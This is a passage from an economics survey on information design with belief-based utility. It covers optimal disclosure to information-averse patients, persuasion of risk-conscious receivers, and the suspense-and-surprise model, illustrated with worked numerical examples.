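Receiving information is a gamble over one's own future beliefs. This gamble raises the agent's expected welfare if welfare is a convex function of its beliefs and lowers it if the function is concave, just as the curvature of $\Phi$ determines the Kreps-Porteus agent's attitude to information.

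The pointwise maximum of convex functions is convex, so an agent that likes information for its own sake also likes information it can act on, and the sender should tell it everything. An agent that dislikes information for its own sake may want all, some or none of it when it can act, because the pointwise maximum of concave functions need not be concave.

Lipnowski and Mathevet's guessing example shows how the balance works. The state is 0 or 1, and $\nu$ is the probability the agent gives to 1. The agent guesses a number between 0 and 1 and loses the squared error of its guess. It also gains $k$ times the variance of its belief, $\nu(1-\nu)$, which is highest when the agent is evenly unsure and zero when it is certain:

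$$u(a,\nu) = k\,\nu(1-\nu) - \mathbb{E}_\nu\big[(\theta-a)^2\big]$$

With the guess held fixed, the second derivative in $\nu$ is $-2k$, so an agent with a positive $k$ dislikes information for its own sake. If it can choose its guess, the best choice is $a=\nu$. Its expected squared error is then $\nu(1-\nu)$, the same variance that it enjoys, and

$$U(\nu) = (k-1)\,\nu(1-\nu)$$

This curve is convex if $k$ is below 1, so the sender should tell the agent everything. If $k$ is above 1, the curve is concave and the sender should tell the agent nothing.

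Suppose $k$ is 0.5 and the prior is one half. With no information, the agent guesses one half and its welfare is −0.125. Revealing the state before the guess raises welfare by 0.125, to 0, but revealing it once the guess is fixed and the agent can no longer use the information lowers welfare by the same amount, to −0.25. If $k$ is 2 instead, welfare is 0.25 with no information and 0 with full disclosure, so a sender that cares about the agent's welfare reveals nothing, even though the agent then guesses less accurately.

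With two states, an agent that is more averse to information needs less of it. For example, if a father is more averse than a mother to learning the sex of their child, the doctor can give the mother the plan that suits her and let her decide what to pass on. With more states, this relationship can break down, because an agent that dislikes hearing about one matter may make up for it by learning more about another.

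### Recommending an act instead of giving the facts

Economists usually simplify disclosure problems with the *revelation principle*. In any plan, the sender can replace each message with a recommendation to take the act the receiver would have chosen on hearing it, and an expected-utility maximiser will follow the recommendation. This works because an act that is best after each of two messages is still best when the receiver can't tell which of them it would have heard.

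With belief-based utility, this can fail. In Lipnowski and Mathevet's counterexample, act 0 is worth nothing and act 1 is worth $\nu(1-\nu)-1/9$, where $\nu$ is the agent's belief. Act 1 might be watching a recorded match, which is worth the time only if the viewer doesn't already know who won. The prior is 0.6, and a signal moves it to 0.1 or 0.9. The variance $\nu(1-\nu)$ is 0.09 at both posteriors, which is less than 1/9, so the agent chooses act 0 whichever signal it sees. If the sender instead says only "choose 0", the agent hears the same message in every case and learns nothing. Its belief stays at 0.6, where the variance is 0.24, so it chooses act 1 despite the advice.

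The agent is right to ignore it, since act 1 is now worth about 0.13, compared with 0 under the original signal. Lipnowski and Mathevet's theorem builds on this. The argument starts with the best plan for an agent that is psychologically averse to information and replaces the messages with recommendations. The agent now knows less, and if it follows the recommendations it is at least as well off, because for any given act it prefers to know less. If it preferred another act, switching would make it better off than under the original plan, which is impossible because that plan was already the best. The agent must therefore be willing to follow the recommendations. The doctor can tell such a patient to diet without explaining what the test implies about his chances.

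The best recommendations can still reveal the state, as in the guessing example with $k$ between 0 and 1, where they are "guess 0" and "guess 1". The theorem is relevant to laws that require senders to disclose all the facts. For an information-averse agent, such a law can never improve on the best recommendations and may do worse. The theorem fails for an agent that enjoys information for its own sake. If that agent has only one available act, it learns nothing from a recommendation and would rather know the state. The proof also requires the sender and the agent to want the same thing.

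### Finding the best plan from its corners

The concave envelope of the agent's own welfare $U$ still gives the most a committed sender can achieve, but it is hard to compute when there are many states. Lipnowski and Mathevet narrow the search with a *posterior cover*, a collection of belief regions such that $U$ is convex on each one. (With two states, the regions are intervals.) More information does no harm within a region, so the sender can split any belief in the interior into beliefs at the corners. At least one best plan therefore uses only *outer points*, the beliefs that are not in the interior of any line segment within a region.

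The method is easiest to apply when the agent's welfare is the sum of a feeling about its belief and an ordinary expected-utility payoff. The best attainable ordinary payoff is convex everywhere, so the sender only has to find the regions of beliefs where the feeling term is convex.

For example, a politician who campaigned on her prior belief $\mu$ must decide whether to go to war. Voters punish her for changing her mind, with a penalty of $\rho$ times the distance between her new belief and $\mu$. The penalty curve has a kink at $\mu$ and is straight on either side, so the outer points are 0, $\mu$ and 1. A plan that uses only these beliefs is a lottery between learning everything and learning nothing, so one of those two extremes must be best. If the ordinary part of her payoff is a loss equal to the squared error of a guess, her expected loss is $\mu(1-\mu)$ when she learns nothing and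 $2\rho\mu(1-\mu)$ when she learns everything. She should therefore seek full information if $\rho$ is below one half and none if it is above.

Temptation can make partial disclosure best. In a 2001 model by Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, an agent that resists a temptation loses as much welfare as its tempted side gives up. Lipnowski and Mathevet imagine a financial adviser whose client can invest or go to Hawaii, where the weather will be perfect with probability 0.6 and rainy with probability 0.4. Suppose investing is worth 0.5 to her in any weather and the holiday is worth nothing to her rational side. Resisting the holiday lowers her welfare by the chance of good weather minus the chance of rain, or by nothing if rain is more likely.

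If the adviser says nothing, she invests and loses 0.2 to self-control, which leaves her with a welfare of 0.3. If he always tells her the forecast, she invests only when it is going to rain, and her average welfare is 0.2. The outer points are 0, one half and 1, and the best plan uses the first two. In one third of the cases where the weather will be perfect, the adviser tells her to go. Otherwise he tells her to invest, and she then thinks rain is as likely as not, so resisting temptation doesn't lower her welfare. She hears this advice 80 percent of the time, so her average welfare is 0.4. Lipnowski and Mathevet conclude that a tempted agent should not know what it is missing.

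### The patient who wants only good news

Some patients want to hear that they are well but would rather not hear that they are ill. Reporting good news and otherwise saying nothing achieves very little, because a patient who knows this plan will take silence to mean that he is ill.

Lipnowski and Mathevet model this patient as the guesser from before, with $\nu$ as his probability of illness and $k$ between 0 and 1. He now chooses a treatment, from 0 (doing nothing) to $\bar a < 1$ (the most drastic option available). If he is probably ill, no treatment is drastic enough. When $\nu$ is below $\bar a$, his welfare curve is convex because he can use whatever he learns. Above $\bar a$, it is concave because he would choose the same treatment anyway, so only his dislike of information affects the curve's shape.

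The best plan has two messages. The doctor gives the all-clear only to healthy patients, and she recommends the drastic treatment to every patient who is ill and to some who are healthy. These false alarms allow ill patients to keep some hope, but they deprive healthy patients of the all-clear and put them through a treatment they don't need. The doctor strikes the right balance when a patient who hears the alarm puts his probability of illness at

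$$\nu^* = \min\{1,\ \bar a/\sqrt{k}\}$$

For example, when $\bar a = 0.6$ and $k = 0.5625$, $\nu^*$ is 0.8. If 40 of every 100 patients are ill, the doctor sounds the alarm for all 40 and for 10 of the 60 healthy patients, and gives the other 50 the all-clear. If 72 are ill, she sounds the alarm for all 72 and for 18 of the 28 healthy patients, and gives only 10 the all-clear.

| Patients who are ill | Say nothing | Tell everything | Best plan |
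|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −0.105 | −0.064 | −0.055 |
| 72% | −0.103 | −0.115 | −0.099 |

In the second row, the patient starts at a belief where small amounts of information only hurt him, and telling him everything is worse than telling him nothing. The doctor should still tell him something, because a small chance of the all-clear more than makes up for the slightly worse news he will otherwise get. If his prior is above 0.8, the doctor should tell him nothing. If $k$ is no more than $\bar a^2$, which is 0.36 here, his dislike of information is too weak to justify any false alarms, and the doctor should tell him everything whatever his prior.

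The formula leaves out that illness is worse than health. Lipnowski and Mathevet point out that subtracting a multiple of $\nu$ would include this without changing the best plan. The patient's beliefs average to the prior under every plan, so every plan would lose the same amount on average.

### An expert who cannot commit

False alarms work only if the doctor commits to them in advance. Once she sees that a patient is healthy, telling him so is better for him, since the all-clear gives him 0 and the alarm gives him −0.27. If she can prove her findings and isn't bound to the plan, she will clear every healthy patient. An alarm or silence then means illness, so the result is full disclosure. When 72 percent of patients are ill, this leaves the patient worse off on average than if the doctor had never run the test.

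Caplin and Leahy study an expert who cares about the receiver but decides what to say after seeing the facts. If she can prove what she knows, she discloses everything. Kőszegi extends the result from two states to a continuous range. The expert wants to reveal the best possible news, so if she says nothing, the receiver infers that the news is not the best. She then wants to reveal the next-best news too, and the same reasoning applies down to the worst.

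The argument depends on the patient being sure that the expert has information. If she might not, she can hide bad news by pretending to know nothing. Suppose the states run evenly from 0 (the worst) to 1 (the best), the patient's mood equals the state he expects, and he has no decision to make. If the expert is informed with probability $q$, she stays silent below a cutoff $\bar s$ that equals the state the patient expects when he hears nothing:

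$$\bar s = \frac{(1-q)\tfrac12 + q\,\bar s^2/2}{(1-q) + q\,\bar s}$$

The cutoff is 0.41 when $q$ is 0.5, 0.24 when $q$ is 0.9, and still 0.09 when $q$ is 0.99. If the patient has a decision to make, the expert may reveal the very worst news as well as good news, and withhold anything in between. She would share the worst news because she cares more about preventing a serious mistake than about sparing his feelings.

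Much of what a doctor knows is judgement that she cannot prove. Kőszegi shows that she can then convey little more than a recommended act, and that she biases it towards the act that suits good news. For instance, she might recommend aggressive treatment for an advanced cancer because recommending palliative care would reveal to the patient that he is dying. He understands her motive and discounts her advice, so on average he is no more hopeful than his prospects warrant. His prospects are worse because the advice is worse, and he does worse the more his feelings matter to her.

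In Kőszegi's model, a doctor who could commit to a disclosure plan would give the best medical advice. The patient's hope is linear in his belief, so a plan can raise average hope only by improving his health. A committed sender can gain from managing feelings themselves only if those feelings are nonlinear in belief, as they are in Lipnowski and Mathevet's examples.

These limits also assume that the patient understands the doctor's motives. Kőszegi considers a naive patient who takes every recommendation at face value. The doctor's slanted recommendations do make this patient more hopeful on average, and he is better off overall than a sophisticated patient, even though his health suffers.

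A doctor may also not know which kind of patient she has. *An agency relationship under general conditions of uncertainty* (Glycopantis and Stavropoulou, 2017) describes a game in which some patients want the full odds and others want only a summary, and the doctor has to choose which to give. She gives the full odds if she thinks it likely enough that the patient wants them. In the main case, a patient who gets the wrong amount of information ignores her advice and his health suffers. He may also ignore her advice if she chose correctly but he believes she didn't.

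A well-meaning sender can still have different goals from the patient. *Information Greenhouse* (2024) puts the survival of a person who avoids medical tests ahead of his peace of mind, and examines how disclosure could persuade him to accept one.

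## A sender with its own aims and an agent that departs from expected utility

The doctors in the models above mostly want what is best for the patient, but a shop, a platform or a prosecutor usually wants the receiver to choose one particular act whatever the state. *Persuading Risk-Conscious Agents* (Anunrojwong, Iyer and Lingenbrink, 2022) studies a sender of this kind facing a *risk-conscious* receiver, which updates by Bayes' rule but whose payoff from an act need not be linear in its belief. This differs from ordinary risk aversion, in which an expected-utility maximiser has a curved utility for money but its payoff is still linear in its belief.

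As in the courtroom example, the sender commits to a disclosure plan, and the receiver hears one signal and chooses. This all happens at one date, so the receiver's attitude to early or late news has no effect. The curvature alone can let the sender get the act it wants in every state, even from a receiver that would refuse if it heard nothing.

### Where the curvature comes from

An agent can depart from expected utility because it is cautious about spread. For example, a customer might join a queue only if the mean wait plus some multiple of its standard deviation is short enough. News about the queue changes the probabilities of different waits, and the standard deviation is not linear in those probabilities. Many risk measures used in finance are also nonlinear in probabilities, including value-at-risk, the loss that a portfolio will exceed only with some small stated probability.

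A later decision can have the same effect, even if the agent maximises expected utility throughout. A firm that buys a data set will use it to choose a course of action, and its present belief also affects that choice. The value of buying, as a function of that belief, therefore has a kink wherever the best course changes.

Disappointment aversion also makes payoffs nonlinear, but it doesn't always help the sender. Given a choice between a sure 45 and a gamble that pays 100 or nothing, Gul's agent with $\beta = 1$ accepts the gamble if the probability of winning is at least 0.62, whereas an agent that maximises expected winnings accepts at 0.45. If the prior is 0.3, a sender that wants the gamble accepted succeeds 48 percent of the time with Gul's agent and 67 percent with the agent that maximises expected winnings.

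More prizes don't change this. Gul's agent prefers a gamble to a sure amount $c$ when its expected gain above $c$ is at least $1+\beta$ times its expected shortfall below $c$. That condition is linear in the probabilities, so the agent chooses like an expected-utility maximiser with a stronger dislike of shortfalls. If both options are uncertain, the comparison need not be linear. The Kreps-Porteus agent also behaves like an expected-utility maximiser if it chooses after hearing the signal and will learn nothing more until the end, because its function $\Phi$ is increasing and so doesn't change the ranking of its options.

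The key property for the sender is therefore the shape of the *acceptance set*, the set of beliefs at which the receiver takes the act the sender wants. If every mixture of accepting beliefs is also accepting, the set is convex, and the curvature gives the sender no new way to persuade a receiver that refuses at its prior.

### Four states and three signals

Anunrojwong and colleagues show what can happen when the set is not convex. There are four equally likely states, numbered 0 to 3. The receiver can accept or refuse. Refusing is worth 0, and accepting is worth

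$$\hat\rho(\mu) = \max\{\mu_0,\mu_1,\mu_2\} - \tfrac{2}{3}$$

where $\mu_i$ is the probability it gives to state $i$. It therefore accepts only if it is at least two-thirds sure of one of the first three states. At the prior, accepting is worth 1/4 − 2/3 = −5/12, so it refuses. If the sender reveals the state, the receiver accepts in states 0, 1 and 2, which is 75 percent of the time.

The sender can do better with three signals. In states 0, 1 and 2 it sends the signal with the matching number, and in state 3 it picks one of the three at random. Each signal then arrives with probability 1/3. Of that, 1/4 comes from the matching state and 1/12 from state 3, so the receiver puts probability 3/4 on the matching state. Accepting is worth 3/4 − 2/3 = 1/12 after every signal, so the receiver always accepts. Anunrojwong and colleagues call this *full persuasion*, meaning that the receiver takes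 the sender's preferred act in every state.

Two signals are not enough to guarantee acceptance. A signal that leads to acceptance must make one of the first three states at least two-thirds likely. That state occurs only a quarter of the time, so the signal can arrive with probability at most (1/4)/(2/3) = 3/8. If both signals led to acceptance, their probabilities would add up to at most 3/4, but they must add up to 1. So at most one signal can lead to acceptance, and the receiver accepts at most 3/8 of the time. With three signals the limit on the total is 9/8, which is more than the required 1.

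### Why a linear payoff gives protection

If the receiver's gain from accepting rather than refusing were instead linear in its belief, a receiver that refuses at its prior would refuse after at least one signal in any plan. If it accepted after every signal, its gain would be non-negative at every posterior. The average of a linear gain over the posteriors equals its value at the prior, so the gain would be non-negative there too, and the receiver would not refuse at its prior. In the four-state example the gain is convex, so its average over the posteriors can be positive even though its value at the prior is negative.

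The protection depends on what the sender counts as a single act. The receiver in the example could be an expected-utility maximiser that pays 2/3 to bet on state 0, 1 or 2 and collects 1 if the bet wins. It then has four acts, refusing and the three bets, and the expected payoff from each is linear in its beliefs. The sender doesn't care which bet the receiver makes, so it can turn one refusal into three kinds of acceptance. On this reading the receiver gains 1/12 on average compared with hearing nothing, although full disclosure would give it 1/4.

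The example also shows why a recommendation to accept no longer works. The receiver accepts because it learns from each signal which state is likely. If the sender replaced all three signals with "accept", the receiver would learn nothing and would refuse. Lipnowski and Mathevet's recommendations worked for information-averse agents partly because the sender and receiver wanted the same thing.

Earlier work had shown that a sender can achieve full persuasion with ambiguous signals, whose probabilities the receiver does not know. Theorists dispute whether this is still possible if the receiver sticks to plans made in advance. In the four-state example, the receiver knows every probability.

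### Finding the best plan

Anunrojwong and colleagues find the best plan by solving a smaller problem than computing the concave envelope. Let $t_a(\omega)$ be the joint probability that the state is $\omega$ and the receiver takes act $a$, and let $v(\omega,a)$ be the sender's payoff. The sender chooses the numbers $t_a(\omega)$ to solve

$$\max \sum_{a}\sum_{\omega} t_a(\omega)\,v(\omega,a) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_a t_a(\omega)=\mu_0(\omega)\ \text{ for every } \omega$$

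where $\mu_0(\omega)$ is now the prior probability of state $\omega$. There is one further condition. For each act the sender uses, the numbers $t_a(\omega)$, rescaled to add up to 1, give the average belief at which the receiver takes that act. This average must lie in the *convex hull* of the beliefs at which the act is best, which is the set of all mixtures of those beliefs.

The average of the beliefs that lead to an act might not lead to that act. After finding the solution, the sender therefore splits each average back into beliefs that lead to the act and sends a separate signal for each. For an expected-utility receiver, the beliefs that lead to an act form a convex set, so one recommendation per act is enough. In general, an act may require as many signals as there are states.

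In the four-state example, the convex hull of the acceptance set contains every belief that gives state 3 a probability of at most 1/3, so full persuasion is possible when the prior on state 3 is no higher than that. If the prior were 0.4, the other states would have a combined probability of 0.6. The sender could pool them with 0.3 of state 3's probability, so the receiver would accept 90 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent under full disclosure.

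The sender's problem becomes a linear program, which computers solve quickly, if there are two acts, the sender always prefers the same one, and whenever the receiver would refuse that act at each of several beliefs, it would also refuse at any mixture of them. The sender then needs only two kinds of signal. One reveals the state. The other leaves the receiver unsure between two states, one in which it would accept the act and one in which it would refuse, at odds that make it indifferent between accepting and refusing.

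### Keeping cautious customers in a queue

Anunrojwong and colleagues apply the method to a service with a single queue. The operator sees how many people are waiting, but arriving customers do not. The operator wants as many customers as possible to join. A customer joins if the mean of her wait plus 2.5 times its standard deviation is at most 7.5, where one unit of time is the average service time. Customers arrive at a rate of 0.95 per unit of time.

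A customer who could see the queue would join if there were no more than two people in it. With three, her mean wait would be 4 and its standard deviation 2, which gives a total of 9. Under the best plan, customers always join when there are three people in the queue and sometimes when there are four. The operator uses four signals to persuade them:

| Signal | Number in the queue, with probabilities | Mean wait |
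|---|---|---|
| Join 1 | 0 (76%) or 4 (24%) | 1.97 |
| Join 2 | 0 (59%) or 3 (41%) | 2.24 |
| Join 3 | 1 (64%) or 3 (36%) | 2.72 |
| Join 4 | 2 (93%) or 3 (7%) | 3.07 |

Each signal leaves the customer indifferent. The mean wait rises and the variance of the wait falls further down the table, so she accepts a longer wait if it is more predictable. The pairs are nested, with 0 and 4 on the outside and 2 and 3 on the inside. Anunrojwong and colleagues call this pattern a "sandwich". The operator can send these signals by announcing the expected wait.

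The operator needs separate signals here too. If it merged them into a single "join" signal, with the same mix of queue lengths, the mean wait would be 2.57 and its standard deviation 2.02. The total would be about 7.6, just over the limit, so the customer would leave.

### How well the sender must know the receiver

These plans assume that the sender knows exactly when the receiver will accept. The four-state plan leaves some margin for error, since it makes the receiver three-quarters sure when two-thirds would be enough. But if the receiver needed to be 76 percent sure, none of the signals would get it to accept.

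Gradwohl, Hu and Smorodinsky (2026), in *Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences*, ask how much a sender loses from a small error of this kind. Their receiver maximises expected utility and chooses at a single date, so their theorems do not cover risk-conscious receivers. The sender knows each of the receiver's utilities only to within a small interval and assigns no probabilities to the values within it. It chooses either the plan with the highest worst-case payoff or the plan with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between its payoff and what it could have achieved had it known the utilities.

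A small error about the receiver's preferences usually lowers the sender's payoff only slightly. In the courtroom example, if the prosecutor knows only that the judge's threshold is between 0.49 and 0.51, he can aim for a belief of 0.51 and get convictions in 58.8 percent of cases instead of 60 percent. Gradwohl and colleagues prove that with finitely many states and acts, the sender's payoff approaches the full-knowledge payoff as the intervals shrink, for all receiver utilities except a set of measure zero. They also show that the exceptions are the cases where the sender's payoff depends on how the receiver breaks ties.

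In their example of an exception, a job candidate is equally likely to be qualified or unqualified, and her choice of referees determines what the recruiter learns. A long contract is worth 1 to her, a short one 0.1 and rejection 0. The recruiter is indifferent between the two contracts when he is certain that she is qualified, and at any other belief he prefers another option to the long contract. If he breaks the tie in her favour, full disclosure gives her 0.5. If he likes the long contract even slightly less, he never offers it. The best she can do then is aim for a belief of 0.75 that she is qualified, at which he offers a short contract, and her payoff falls to about 0.07.

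Such cases can occur even though they have measure zero. Gradwohl and colleagues describe an official who approves an application only when certain that it is sound and otherwise passes it to a colleague. They also describe compromises, such as a venture fund's offer of half loan and half investment, that the decision-maker finds acceptable only when exactly indifferent between the two extremes. The theorem also sets no common standard for how precisely the sender must know the utilities, which varies from problem to problem.

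### Learning how far the receiver moves

A sender that deals with the same receiver repeatedly can learn from its choices. Pan, Tambe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver*, study a receiver that moves only part of the way from its prior $\mu_0$ to the Bayesian posterior $\nu$. It maximises expected utility at the belief

$$\hat\nu = (1-\alpha)\,\mu_0 + \alpha\,\nu$$

The sender knows the prior and the utilities but not $\alpha$, which stays fixed. In each round, nature draws a new state, the sender chooses a plan and sends a signal, and the receiver acts. Each round repeats the same single-date problem, and the receiver has no preference about when it learns.

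In their two-state illustration, the prior is 0.25, the receiver acts at a belief of 0.60, and $\alpha$ is 0.70. The signal must therefore produce a Bayesian posterior of 0.75, and the sender can get the act it wants in a third of rounds. If the sender wrongly assumed a Bayesian receiver and aimed for 0.60, the receiver's belief would reach only 0.495 and it would never act. Underestimating $\alpha$ does the sender much less harm. If it assumed $\alpha$ was 0.60, it would aim for 0.83 and still succeed in 30 percent of rounds.

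Pan and colleagues build their algorithm on this asymmetry. The sender starts with stronger evidence than it needs and weakens it in small steps until the receiver stops acting. It then returns to the last level that worked, squares the step size to make it much smaller, and repeats. Over $T$ rounds, its total loss compared with a sender that knows $\alpha$ grows no faster than $\log\log T$, and no algorithm can achieve a slower rate. Ordinary binary search overshoots more often and gives a bound of $\log T$. For a million rounds, $\log\log T$ is about 4 and $\log T$ is about 20 in base 2, before multiplying by problem-dependent constants.

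The same result holds with any finite number of states and acts, provided that the receiver has a single best act at its prior and never takes an act that can tie for best but is never strictly best. The sender's learning does not leave the receiver worse off than hearing nothing. The receiver's distorted belief lies between its prior and the Bayesian posterior, so an act that looks better than the default at the distorted belief is better by at least as much at the Bayesian posterior.

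### Changing how cautious the receiver will be

Timing matters in *Bayesian Risk Preference Persuasion* (Liu, 2026). The receiver will learn the state later, and the sender can speak only before then. When the receiver learns the state, it adjusts its caution in a way that depends on what it believed beforehand. That earlier belief would stop mattering at this point if the receiver maximized expected utility.

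The receiver measures risk by averaging the worst part of the loss distribution. In Liu's example, it averages the worst two thirds before it learns anything. The state is equally likely to be concentrated, where the loss is 52 or 28 with equal chances, or dispersed, where it is 60 or 0 with equal chances. If the sender says nothing, the risk is 49. If the receiver learns that the state is concentrated, it averages the worst five sixths of the losses and gets 42.4. If it learns that the state is dispersed, it averages the worst half and gets 60. Changing the fraction in this way keeps the receiver's evaluations consistent over time, because 42.4 and 60, weighted by 5/4 and 3/4, average to the original 49.

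A signal that changes the earlier belief changes these revisions:

| Sender's plan | Earlier probability of the concentrated state | Average risk after learning the state |
|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | 1/2 | 51.2 |
| Reveal the state early | 0 or 1 | 45.5 |
| Raise perceived risk as far as possible | 1/3 or 1 | 51.5 |

Under every plan, the receiver eventually learns the state and faces the same losses with the same odds. Suppose it buys protection only if the perceived risk is above 50. If the sender stays silent, the receiver perceives a risk of 60 in the dispersed state and buys protection. If the sender reveals the state early, the receiver perceives a risk of 45 there and buys nothing. An attacker would therefore prefer to reveal the state early, while someone who wants the system protected would prefer silence. The sender can only approach the last two plans in the table, because Liu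 does not allow signals that rule a state out completely.

The sender can also lower the average by much more (5.7) than it can raise it (0.3). Liu gives a general condition that guarantees the sender can lower the average risk, but losses that are never negative, like those here, cannot satisfy it. So the evidence that the sender can gain comes from direct calculation in particular cases.

In one such case, a reinsurer sells cover to an insurer that faces either a riskier or a safer state. The more likely the insurer thought the riskier state was, the more cautious it will be after learning the state, even if it turns out to be the safer one. The reinsurer gains nothing from disclosure if the insurer would buy cover in both states anyway. If the insurer would buy in neither, the reinsurer can gain by sometimes making the riskier state seem more likely, but this means making it seem less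 likely at other times.

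## Suspense and surprise

Agents who prefer one-shot resolution would pay to avoid getting news in instalments, whereas sports fans and mystery readers pay for instalments of news about outcomes they can't affect. Ely, Frankel and Kamenica (2015) modelled this taste in *Suspense and Surprise* and worked out how a committed sender can best satisfy it.

Their receiver is a Bayesian audience that cares about its belief path. A moment is suspenseful if the audience's belief is about to change a lot, and surprising if it has just changed a lot. Let $p_t$ be the probability that the audience gives, in period $t$, to one of two sides winning a match. In the main version of the model,

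$$\text{suspense}_t = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_t\big[(p_{t+1}-p_t)^2\big]}, \qquad \text{surprise}_t = |p_t - p_{t-1}|$$

Suspense is the standard deviation of the next belief, and surprise is the distance between the current belief and the last one. The audience's utility is the total suspense or surprise over all periods. If there are more than two outcomes, both measures are calculated by summing the squared changes in belief across outcomes before taking the square root.

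Suppose the audience gives the favourite a 0.9 chance of winning and the next moment will decide the match. Suspense is $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1} = 0.3$, whoever wins. Surprise will be 0.1 if the favourite wins and 0.9 if it loses. Unlike suspense, surprise depends only on what happened, not on what else could have happened.

The square root is one example of a concave utility, under which extra variance in the same period adds less and less utility. Ely and colleagues defend this assumption by comparing two novels. One drops clues in every chapter. In the other, nothing happens except in a single chapter, a third of the way through, that names the murderer. With a concave utility, a reader who likes suspense prefers the first novel.

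### Spreading a fixed amount of variance

A sender that wants to maximise suspense should reveal the outcome by the last period, since a vaguer ending would waste some of the available variance. The final belief $p_T$ is then 0 or 1, and its variance around the prior is $p_0(1-p_0)$. The change from $p_0$ to $p_T$ is the sum of the changes in each period. Each of these has an expected value of zero given everything that came before, so they are uncorrelated and their variances add up:

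$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}\big[(p_{t+1}-p_t)^2\big] = p_0(1-p_0)$$

The prior therefore fixes the total, and the sender can choose only how to divide it between periods. Because utility is concave, the best division is an equal one. After $t$ of $T$ periods, the remaining variance must be

$$p_t(1-p_t) = \Big(1-\frac{t}{T}\Big)\,p_0(1-p_0)$$

This equation has two solutions, one above a half and one the same distance below. The audience always thinks one side is ahead, and in each period it either becomes a little surer or switches sides. If it holds belief $H_t$ in the leader and the next high value is $H_{t+1}$, the beliefs average out only if the chance of a switch is

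$$\frac{H_{t+1}-H_t}{2H_{t+1}-1}$$

With four periods and an even prior, the total variance is 1/4, so each period gets 1/16:

| Period | Belief in the leading side | Chance of a reversal | Old leader's fall in a reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | – | – |
| 2 | 0.854 | 14.6% | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.933 | 9.2% | 0.79 |
| 4 | 1 | 6.7% | 0.93 |

Reversals become rarer and larger as the end approaches. A sender that already knows the winner can produce these reversals with noisy signals, as with the ladder of small disappointments.

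In the four-period plan, suspense is $\sqrt{1/16} = 1/4$ in every period, for a total of 1. If the sender reveals everything at once, total suspense is $\sqrt{1/4} = 1/2$. With $T$ periods, the best plan gives $\sqrt{T}$ times the suspense of one-shot disclosure. One-shot disclosure gives the least suspense of any plan that reveals the outcome by the end. In the four-period plan, the first leader stays ahead throughout about 72 percent of the time, but the audience feels exactly as much suspense then as when the lead changes.

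The sender cannot create suspense about a certain outcome, and can create less when one outcome is already likely. With a prior of 0.9, the best four-period plan yields suspense of 0.6, compared with 1 at a prior of 0.5. The sender has more freedom when there are more than two outcomes. A mystery writer can keep every suspect plausible until the last page or eliminate them one by one, and both can be optimal if the remaining uncertainty falls by the same amount in each chapter.

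Most sports cannot follow the optimal plan, because an equaliser makes the outcome more uncertain instead of less. Ely and colleagues suggest a game that could, in which the last side to score wins and the goal shrinks as time passes. They also study organisers with less control. If a favourite wins each game with probability 0.6, the most suspenseful series is the best of 23, but at 0.7 it is the best of five and at 0.8 a single game. A longer series releases information more slowly, but it also makes the favourite more likely to win overall. When two candidates compete in a series of independent, winner-take-all state primaries, the order of the primaries does not affect expected suspense or surprise.

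### Why a sender of surprises breaks its promise

The best plan for surprise is harder to find, and Ely and colleagues solve for it exactly only when there are a few periods. For two periods and an even prior, the best plan is the gradual tree from the Saturday prize example, which moves the belief to 3/4 or 1/4 on Wednesday and reveals the outcome on Friday.

| Plan | Wednesday belief | Total suspense | Expected total surprise |
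|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal everything at once | 0 or 1, or still 1/2 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Best for surprise | 1/4 or 3/4 | 0.683 | 0.625 |
| Best for suspense | 0.146 or 0.854 | 0.707 | 0.604 |

With three periods, the belief again moves first to 3/4 or 1/4. It then moves to certainty or back to 1/2 with equal probability, and the last period resolves any remaining uncertainty.

Half the time, the three-period plan ends after two messages, and the total surprise is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. Otherwise the belief returns to the middle before the final message, and the total is 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/2 = 1. The average is 3/4. A sender that could choose as it went along would always pick the second kind of path. But an audience that expected this would know that its belief was going to return to the middle, so the first message would no longer move it. The only surprise left would be the 1/2 at the end, as with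 one-shot disclosure. Ely and colleagues show that without commitment, every path must give the same surprise in equilibrium, so the sender can do no better than reveal everything at once.

"Suspense and Surprise" gives the example of a novelist who has built a strong case against the butler and is tempted to reveal in the last chapter that the maid did it. If her readers expect tricks like this, they won't believe the early clues. She needs to publish some novels in which the butler really did it, even though those are duller. A television channel that reruns only matches with great comebacks has the same problem, because comebacks stop surprising its viewers. Live sport largely avoids it, since a team with a big lead doesn't want to lose it just to entertain the audience. The suspense-optimal plan doesn't create this temptation either, because it gives the same suspense on every path.

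Over many periods, the two plans also move beliefs differently. Under the suspense plan, the belief drifts towards certainty with an occasional large jump, and from an even prior its expected total movement approaches 1. Under the surprise plan, the belief moves up and down in small steps while much time remains, and its expected total movement grows roughly as $0.4\sqrt{T}$, which is about 4 over a hundred periods. Ely and colleagues compare the suspense plan to football, where goals are rare and decisive, and the surprise plan to basketball. In their ten-period calculations, the surprise plan creates almost as much suspense as the suspense plan, but the suspense plan creates much less surprise. So a sender whose audience likes both should probably stay close to the surprise plan.

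### Getting someone to keep watching or place a bet

A sender can influence the choices of someone who enjoys suspense by changing when they learn the result, without changing the odds of that result. For example, a viewer might watch the next part of a four-part programme only if it offers at least 0.2 units of suspense. Under the suspense-optimal plan, each part offers 0.25, so he watches to the end. If the programme saves all the information about the result for the last part, he leaves at the start, unless he looks beyond the next part. If it reveals the result in the first part, he leaves after that part.

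Ely and colleagues point out that a casino could combine a weekend's gambling into one large bet, but that the gambler would miss the suspense and surprise of each card or spin. They also cite Caplin and Leahy's suggestion that people may bet on their favourite team to make a match more suspenseful.

For example, suppose a gambler can stake 10 dollars on an even chance of getting back 19, so that he loses 50 cents on average. He values a unit of suspense at 80 cents, and each period he spends waiting costs him 5 cents of his time. The casino can choose how many periods to use, and it follows the suspense-optimal plan:

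| Periods | Total suspense | Value of suspense minus cost of time | Does he bet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 35 cents | No |
| 4 | 1 | 60 cents | Yes |
| 16 | 2 | 80 cents | Yes |
| 64 | 4 | 0 cents | No |

In every row, the chance of winning is one half, and the gambler believes this when he decides. The casino does best with sixteen periods, and even then he won't accept a bet that loses more than 80 cents on average. If he placed no value on his time, there would be no limit in the model to the average loss he would accept, because more periods always give more suspense.

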